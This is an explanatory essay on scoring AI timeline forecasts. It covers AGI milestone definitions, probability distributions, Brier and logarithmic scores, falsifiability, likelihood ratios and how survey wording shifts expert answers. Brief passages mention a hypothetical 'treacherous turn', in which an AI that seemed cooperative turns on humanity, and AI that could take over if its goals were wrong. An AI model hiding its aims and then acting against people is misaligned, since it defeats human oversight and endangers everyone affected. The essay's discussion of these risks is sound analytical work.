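# AI timeline forecasts: the problems of scoring them, and planning research across scenarios

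## What a timeline forecast says and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Other forecasts are about when AI research will be automated, or when AI will start to change the whole economy. People who work on AI safety and governance rely heavily on these forecasts, because a research programme that needs ten years is a poor choice if the development it prepares for is three years away.

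The forecasters' medians range from 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, to 2050 (assuming AGI comes this century) for the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This disagreement raises the questions of whether anyone can tell whose timeline is right before the date arrives and, if nobody can, what researchers should do. Kokotajlo and the panel were also forecasting slightly different things, so this section starts with what a timeline forecast has to contain.

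### What "AGI by 2035" leaves out

The forecast "AGI by 2035" cannot be checked in 2035 as written, because it lacks a milestone (the defined capability or event whose date is in question), a probability, and a judge.

The forecast "AGI by 2035" has already come true by some accounts and is still open by others. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports other views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the language models of a few years ago. Joscha Bach,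 one of the researchers who took up the term early, thinks current systems still fall short because they need far too much text and computing power to learn what they learn.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues against dropping the term "AGI". He compares AGI to a cloud that hikers plan to climb through. They can't say at which step they enter it, but at some point they are plainly inside, and later plainly above. Thinking of it as a cloud helps them decide at the bottom whether to bring ropes, but becomes less useful as they approach its edge. Ord thinks we have already reached the first mist. For planning, he prefers a later threshold, "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

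The other response is to write the milestone down in detail. Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is a well-known attempt. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a betting site, reproduces the terms. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it
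- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
- average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try

The question closes as soon as someone demonstrates such a system, developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts votes that a system meets them. Brockman's remark would not be enough, since he did not address these criteria.

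Precise questions have drawbacks, though. An AI that could do every office job in the world but could not put the car together would leave the question open, and many people who follow the forecast presumably care more about the jobs. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, mentions a colleague who knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI". Sempere sees two options and likes neither. Forecasters can answer slightly different questions under one name, or they can put a great deal of effort into definitions.

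### Why a median hides most of the forecast

A forecast of "by 2035" could mean a 51% chance or a 95% chance, and it doesn't give the chance by 2030 or 2050. A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all possible dates and "never".

Ord discusses one such distribution, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually ...". The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by then. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suspects that almost everyone who hears "four years" takes it to mean three to five. A policymaker who understood the whole distribution would hear something closer to "maybe next year, maybe six presidential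 terms from now, and there's a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range".

The same forecast, split by US presidential term, assigns 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. That adds up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. So Kokotajlo's version of "AGI by 2035" would be "roughly a 70% chance by 2035 of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This wording is much better, but someone would still have to judge whether AI had reached that level.

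Some disagreements about timelines may come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Someone worried about catastrophe might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, while someone more conservative might say that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord would not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

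### Resolution and calibration

Once the date passes or the milestone arrives, someone has to rule on the question under criteria fixed in advance. This ruling is called the question's resolution. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract that tells forecasters what they are predicting and how the site will judge them. If two careful readers interpret the question differently, one of them will score badly through no fault of their own.

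Sometimes a question can't be resolved fairly, and nobody gets a score. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts stay unclear, for instance because reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't fit them, or when one of the question's assumptions turns out to be false. Metaculus notes that these problems are more likely for questions about the more distant future, because the author has to foresee more of the ways that events could fail to fit the wording. For its most important questions, it gives a person or small group, called a Resolution Council, the authority to decide the outcome.

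With enough resolved questions, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they call 70% likely happen. Calibration doesn't show whether any single forecast was good, and a well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days. A forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. If another says "90%" on half of the mornings and "10%" on the rest, and rain follows at those rates, that forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gives far more information about the weather.

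### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number that can be used to compare forecasters. The obvious rule, which scores people by the probability they gave to whatever happened, rewards them for exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who reports the true chance of 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, while someone who knows the true chance but reports 5% averages 0.80.

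A proper scoring rule removes that incentive because forecasters get their best expected score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. A rule that only checks whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because it scores 51% and 99% the same.

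The Brier score is strictly proper. For one question it is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The score for a whole record is the average over all the questions, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. The forecaster who always says "50%" averages 0.25, and the one who alternates between 90% and 10% averages 0.09.

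A little algebra shows why honesty pays. If forecasters believe that the chance is q but report p, their expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is there whatever they report. The first is the cost of misreporting, and it vanishes only when p = q.

The logarithmic score is ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better here, and a perfect score is 0, though statisticians often flip the sign so that lower is better. The forecaster who says 70% gets ln(0.7) = −0.36 if the event happens and ln(0.3) = −1.20 if it doesn't. The table gives both scores for several reports, and the average that a forecaster who believes 70% should expect from each report.

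| Report | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

Under both rules, a forecast of 70% has the best expected score. But if the event happens, the person who said 99% gets the best score in the table, whatever they believed. This is one reason Metaculus tells its users that the score on a single question is not very informative.

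The rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes, so choosing a rule requires deciding which mistakes matter most. The worst possible Brier score is 1. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets minus infinity, which is why Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of rule can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose nine out of ten events happen, and one forecaster said 99% for all ten while another said 75% for all ten. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.113), but the second has the better total logarithmic score (−3.98 against −4.70). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such disagreements between proper rules can persist even with unlimited data, as long as the forecasters are imperfect.

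An advantage of the logarithmic score is that its total is easy to interpret. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) shows that, if the events are independent, the scores add up to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the full set of outcomes. For example, two events forecast at 70% that both happen score −0.36 each, or about −0.71 in total, which is the natural logarithm of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

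### Scoring a date

Both rules extend from yes-or-no questions to distributions over dates. The logarithmic score depends on how much probability the forecaster put on the date that came up. Suppose one forecaster spreads 100% evenly over the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, and another spreads it evenly over the five years from 2030 to 2034. If the milestone arrives in 2032, the narrow forecast gets ln(0.2) = −1.61 and the broad one gets ln(0.05) = −3.00. If it arrives in 2035, the broad forecast still gets −3.00, but the narrow one gets minus infinity, although it missed by only one year. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by adding a small amount of probability across the question's whole range.

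The continuous ranked probability score penalizes near misses less heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that it is equivalent to taking the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by this date?" at every date and adding up the results. A forecast that misses by one year therefore receives a much smaller penalty than one that misses by twenty.

A deadline question such as "AGI by 2035" can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If it stopped the average at an early yes, forecasters could game it by starting at nearly 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore counts the remaining days up to the scheduled close as zeros, so forecasters who were right sometimes get a surprisingly small score when a question resolves early.

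### Conditional forecasts and leverage

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of AGI by 2035 if governments agree to limit the computing power used for training. It can be scored only if the condition comes true. When Metaculus asks a pair of questions, one for "if yes" and one for "if no", it annuls the one whose condition was not met.

Leverage is how much good an effort would do if a particular timeline scenario is true. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, so starting one today has almost no leverage if transformative AI is two years away and possibly a lot if it is fifteen years away. Someone choosing what to work on therefore needs estimates of both the probability of each scenario and the leverage in it, and the most likely scenario may not be the one where their work would do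 the most good.

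## Scoring theory: why one distant event tells forecasters apart so slowly

Scoring rules work well when a forecaster has many outcomes to average over. A timeline forecast has one outcome, which may be decades away, and critics often call such forecasts unfalsifiable. They could mean any of three things:

- The forecast has no date or no criterion, so nobody could ever rule on it.
- The forecast is a probability, so no single outcome can prove it wrong.
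- The result will come too late to help anyone.

### Forecasts without a criterion

Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this in a year's time. Benaich takes grading more seriously than most, and graded two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Benaich also holds that a prediction with several conditions has to be judged on all of them, not just the easiest, but that rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

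Detailed criteria like Barnett's would make it possible to grade the prediction, but forecasters may be tempted to leave them out. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but less useful than detailed ones.

### Forecasts that no single outcome can refute

Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific statement, admitted that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification". A forecast is strictly falsifiable only if it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance that AI as good as top human experts would come after January 2037 or never, so ten years without it wouldn't refute him.

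Requiring forecasters to rule something out wouldn't separate the experts from the bluffers. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) imagine a tester, Alice, who wants to know which colours of ball are in an urn. She pays Bob for a theory only if it rules out at least one of the n possible colours, and she fines him if that colour comes up. If Bob knows nothing, he can rule out one colour at random, and his chance of a fine is only 1/n whatever the urn contains.

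The same trick would work for timelines. Suppose every forecaster had to name one year between 2027 and 2046 in which AGI certainly won't arrive. Someone who knows nothing about AI could pick a year at random and would have at most a 5% chance of being wrong. An expert who thinks every year is possible would have to lie. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that a version of the trick still works when Alice has unlimited data and can set the fine as high as she likes. But they also find another contract, based on a new kind of test, that informed experts accept and ignorant ones turn down. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) reply that falsifiability regains some of its power if informed experts can learn more.

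Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, even though an uninformed expert tested alone can pass any test. The natural test is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, prove that essentially no other ranking meets three reasonable conditions. Two of them are that the ranking ignores who the forecasters are and that a forecaster with the correct model shouldn't expect a rival to come out far ahead. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is also the gap between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores.

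So a probabilistic timeline can lose to another timeline even though nothing can refute it. The trouble is how long this takes.

### How much ten quiet years would show

Suppose forecaster A has a median of 5 years for AGI and forecaster B has a median of 25. For simplicity, assume each thinks the yearly chance of AGI, h, stays constant until it arrives. The probability of n years without AGI is then (1 − h)ⁿ. Solving (1 − h)⁵ = 0.5 gives a yearly chance of 12.9% for A, and solving (1 − h)²⁵ = 0.5 gives 2.7% for B.

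| What happens | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI for 5 years | 50% | 87% | 1.7 to 1 for B |
| No AGI for 10 years | 25% | 76% | 3.0 to 1 for B |
| No AGI for 20 years | 6% | 57% | 9.2 to 1 for B |
| AGI arrives in year 1 | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.7 to 1 for A |
| AGI arrives in year 5 | 7.4% | 2.4% | 3.0 to 1 for A |
| AGI arrives in year 15 | 1.9% | 1.9% | even |

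These ratios are small for two people who disagree so much. Someone initially undecided between A and B would be 64% confident in B after five quiet years and 75% confident after ten. It would take 27 quiet years to reach 20 to 1 in B's favor. The ratio in A's favor could never get that high. The best result for A is AGI in the first year, which gives 4.7 to 1 and leaves nothing more to observe.

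Suppose A and B were forecasting separate, independent events and gave each one the same 12.9% and 2.7%. Reaching 20 to 1 would then take between thirty and fifty questions, depending on who was right. Weather forecasters could answer that many in two months. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove a general version of this. Their test gives a result quickly once the two forecasts have differed by enough in enough periods, and the number of periods required doesn't depend on who the forecasters are.

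They also prove that no test can identify the correct forecaster with certainty unless some set of outcomes has a probability of 100% under one forecast and 0% under the other. A and B both think AGI could come in any year, so even in hindsight we could only say that one of them was probably closer.

The evidence builds up slowly partly because A isn't very confident. If A had put 95% on the event happening within five years, five years without it would favour B by about 17 to 1. Forecasters who make bold claims about the near future can lose credibility much faster than those with broad distributions.

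### Forecasters who keep moving the date

Suppose A says in January 2027 that the median date for AGI is five years away, and says the same in January 2032. Anyone who checks only the latest statement will never find A wrong, because the date is always in the future. A may still be honest. If A thinks the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the median stays five years away until it arrives, and A can repeat the forecast without changing views. The five years without AGI still count against A by 1.7 to 1, provided that somebody kept the 2027 forecast.

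A could also adopt B's forecast in 2032, after which the likelihood ratio stops changing. This might be a sensible change of mind or a way to dodge the test, and an outsider can't tell which. With dated snapshots, we don't need to know, because we can score each forecast over the period in which A held it. A then scores worse than B for the first five years and the same as B afterwards.

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, gives a rare example of such a record in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then rose to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and then rose to 2035. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)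 moved Kokotajlo's median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers if it had to pick one or the other. These forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, rather than just pushing them back each year.

The record also shows why a median isn't enough. The 2070 figure is a guess, inferred from Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI. Several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its forecast, but they exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with a new median. The group concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Saving a dated, full distribution for a fixed milestone would have prevented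 these problems.

Snapshots can also reveal bad forecasting before anything resolves. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about a dozen named forecasters. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. Later in 2025, only one moved to an earlier date and several moved to later ones. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, because if they expect to move later, they should move now. I don't think the swings alone prove a mistake, since everyone was reacting to the same news.

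For forecasts about a fixed date, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest a more formal test for excess volatility, based on a criterion from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. If forecasters update correctly, the squares of their changes in probability should add up, on average, to the uncertainty they have removed, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). If someone moves from 50% to 80% and back five times, the squares add up to 10 × 0.3² = 0.90, but the uncertainty ends where it started, at 0.25. This forecaster is probably overreacting to news. The test requires repeated probabilities for the same event, such as AGI by 2035, so it can't be applied to a list of medians alone.

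### Other obstacles

Even carefully recorded forecasts can be impossible to score if the definition of the milestone changes as it gets closer. The meaning of "AGI" has already changed, as Musser notes, and numerical thresholds can have the same problem. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI explores unfamiliar environments, with the testers' standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A question about whether AI would reach 90% could resolve either way unless its author had specified the setup.

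Forecasters can also change the question after publishing a forecast, with good reasons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been making this assumption, although its published materials implied that they were allowing for slowdowns. The new version is clearer, but it isn't quite comparable with the old one, and nobody will be able to score it if governments slow AI down.

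Forecasts may also affect what happens. In what Sempere calls the prevention paradox, a forecast shows that some risk is high, people act on it, and the risk falls. The forecaster then looks wrong because people heeded the forecast. Asking for the probability if nobody acts doesn't help, because somebody will act and the question won't resolve. A warning can also increase the risk. Sempere quotes a 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

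Rewards are another difficulty. Scoring rules encourage honesty only if the prize is worth the same whatever happens. Sempere's example is a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, where forecasters have a reason to say no, because a prize would mean little to them if the answer were yes. The size of this effect is easy to work out. If forecasters believe the chance is q, and the prize is worth w times as much after the event as it would be otherwise, their best report is

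p = qw / (qw + 1 − q).

If a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the prize would lose nine-tenths of its value if it did, the best report is 9% under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. If nobody would be alive to collect the prize after the event, the best report is 0%. This gives forecasters an incentive to predict later dates than they believe, although those who care mainly about their reputation today may not respond to it.

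The last obstacle is that each forecaster answers few independent questions. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. The first catastrophe takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then forecasters who say "2%" have a slightly worse record than those who say "almost zero". If it happens in year 50, a forecaster who always said 2% has a total Brier score of 0.98, nearly the same as the 1.00 of one who always said 0.1%. The logarithmic score separates them better, at −4.9 against −7.0, and Karger and colleagues recommend it for rare disasters because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

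Asking more questions about AI helps less than asking unrelated questions would, because the answers are correlated. If coding models improve unexpectedly fast, questions about benchmarks, company revenue and automation may all resolve early. A forecaster who made one lucky guess about coding would then seem to have been right many times.

### The trade-off between rigour and relevance

Some views about AI make hardly any predictions that we could check in time. Sempere says certain pessimistic positions are unfalsifiable until a "treacherous turn", when an AI that had seemed cooperative turns on humanity. As evidence, Sempere cites a series of debates in late 2021 involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI. The debates did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets, apparently because the participants' views on the near future weren't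 strong enough to bet on.

Karger and colleagues describe a general trade-off between rigour and relevance: the questions that matter most to policymakers may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may reveal little about the long run. They recommend asking both kinds. Teams of good forecasters would predict each other's answers to the long-range questions, which gives feedback within days. The short-range questions would cover clusters of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others.

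A good warning sign could provide as much evidence as many years of waiting. Suppose A gives an 80% chance to some development within two years, and B gives it 30%. If it happens, the result favours A by 2.7 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours B by 3.5 to 1. Either result provides roughly as much evidence as ten years without AGI. Three independent signs with the same forecasts would favour A by about 19 to 1 if all three happened. But these results are evidence about timelines only if A and B disagree about the signs because they disagree about AGI. Otherwise B can do worse on the short-range questions and still reasonably keep the long timeline.

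To find signs that matter, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to build conditional trees, which state in advance how an early event would change the probability of a later one. In their illustration, the early event is AI scoring above 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030. If it happens, the chance of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. A useless tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, after which the chance of such growth is 15% either way. They rate each early event with an evidence ratio:

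evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts / average spread among forecasters within each branch.

The ratio's denominator also includes a small constant. If the forecasters' standard deviation is 10 percentage points in each branch, the benchmark has a ratio of 3.5 and the World Series has a ratio of zero. The ratio's weakness is that it measures what forecasters believe about the link, so a worthless sign will get an excellent ratio if they all share a mistaken theory of how AI affects growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how quickly the predictive value of such signs fades.

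They also propose measuring a forecast's usefulness as its accuracy multiplied by how early it arrives, because even a perfect forecast is worthless if it comes too late for anyone to act. In their model, accuracy falls with the square root of the number of years ahead, as d^√years. With d = 0.75, forecasts keep about 40% of their initial accuracy at ten years and 13% at fifty, and the most useful forecasts look five to ten years ahead. If accuracy decays more slowly, with d = 0.9, that range becomes twenty to forty years. They stress that these curves are guesses, so the model is better for seeing which factors matter than for choosing a horizon.

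Karger and colleagues are optimistic partly because of simulations by Millner and Heyen, in which policymakers could often replace long-range forecasts with short-range ones with acceptable losses. This works only if policymakers can change course as new data arrive, so the simulations are less reassuring for a research programme that takes ten years to produce any results.

### Sempere's other hurdles

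Several of Sempere's remaining hurdles come from the way people currently run forecasting, and some have fairly direct remedies:

- **Habits from short-range questions.** Forecasters learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect. This may serve them badly over decades, and they may not notice where the intuition came from.
- **Questions that don't inform decisions.** A Metaculus tournament on AI asked how many language-processing papers researchers would post by 2030. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, but admits that such questions may be harder to forecast well.
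- **Vague concepts.** Forecasters can combine several overlapping questions into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, has done. This costs more, and forecasters can find a bundle of similar questions dull.
- **Missing data.** Forecasters need regular, public figures on things like model size, computing prices and algorithmic efficiency before they can extrapolate trends.
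- **Too little time and cooperation.** Most forecasters are hobbyists who spend little time on each question, and competitive scoring gives them a reason to keep information to themselves. Teams, or scoring rules that reward sharing, would help with the second problem.

A deeper problem is that the truth may not be among the theories anyone is considering. Sempere notes that observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. The likelihood ratio can't fix this. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain while another always gives 10%. The test rightly ranks the first higher, but both are wrong. Ten quiet years could likewise favour B over A even if neither is right about how AI develops.

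Sempere suggests three ways forward. The easiest, which Sempere calls a "Faustian bargain", is to give more weight to the long-range forecasts of people who do well on short-range questions, and hope that the skill carries over. The most ambitious is to build a better forecasting system around specific decisions. A middle option is to write down competing hypotheses about AI, turn pundits' worldviews into explicit probabilities, and listen less to the pundits whose predictions fail. Sempere hopes this would let people anticipate developments six months to two years sooner.

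## Surveys: how wording and the choice of judge change the answer

Nobody can score a single timeline forecast soon, so many people look instead at what large groups of experts expect. Averaging their answers cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone shares. If the wording of a question pushes most people towards a later date, a bigger sample will make the average more precise without removing that bias.

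### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 researchers from six leading publication venues. Its main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

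The 2047 date combines answers to two wordings of the same question. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and estimated the probability by each. A consistent forecaster would describe the same distribution either way, but the people who estimated years put the 50% point 17 years ahead, and the people who estimated probabilities put it 34 years ahead. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces better forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

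Wording affected the answers in other rounds too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which timelines were 57% shorter when researchers had to name years. The analysis also looked at demographic differences, but only the wording significantly predicted the length of a respondent's timeline.

### All tasks or all occupations

A separate group of respondents in 2023 forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2116, 69 years after the date for all tasks. This is strange, because an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every round that Grace and colleagues report. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the 2016 medians as 45 years for tasks and 120 years for occupations, although the two questions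 were supposed to be logically equivalent.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median raw answers from 2023, before curve fitting.

| Milestone | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

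Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through real jobs may make automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or considered adoption despite the instructions.

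If the examples made people think harder, the later date is probably the more considered one. But if people were thinking about adoption, they were answering a different question from the one they were asked.

Adamczewski finds that other writers have quoted the tasks date much more often than the occupations date. Combining both questions, and using the median respondent instead of the average probability, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So a different but reasonable analysis of the same survey moves the headline date by 26 years. Averaging the years would give a useless result, because a few extreme answers put the mean date for a 50% chance of full automation about 784,000 years away.

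Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year, partly because the respondents disagree so much. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mixes up two survey questions. It cites the 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That standard comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet than "every task".

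### How stable the dates are

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran that older survey in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the results. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040, and the medians of the four groups surveyed ranged from 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts survey's date for all tasks barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but a year later it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

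The questions stayed the same, so wording can't explain this drop. Even the people who named probabilities in 2023 gave a shorter timeline (34 years) than the combined forecast of 2022 (37 years). The 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which presumably changed many researchers' minds. But their expectations for narrower tasks changed less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

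A stable average can also hide changes in individual views. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares the 2016 and 2019 surveys and finds that the overall date moved only from 2058 to 2060. (It calculates the 2016 date slightly differently.) But among people who answered both times, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, so their expected wait grew by eleven years over the three years between surveys.

The 2023 results are out of date, because AI Impacts has published its 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In the *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, recommends treating the answers as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

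### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. Respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. Researchers from this group were less likely to respond, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The choice of community matters much more. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of a different group of respondents, many of them early in AI careers, expected the same "every task" milestone by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide on another milestone. Among staff of the AI company Anthropic, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's staff know more about AI than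 most people do, but many probably chose to work there because they expected a lot from AI.

### A panel that rules on its own question

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Experts take the surveys fairly seriously. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three.

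Wave 8, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

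A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, with "top human performance" as the standard and no limit on cost. Anyone who quotes the result should use the full version.

The question is whether more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists under this definition. Settling a question by what people say rather than by an observed fact is called intersubjective resolution. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will reach this majority in time. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

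The usual summary, "experts expect AGI by 2050", leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The answers also depend on how panellists expect each other to judge. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. Such a delay is plausible, given that Huang and Bach already disagree about whether AGI is here.

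### Reciprocal scoring

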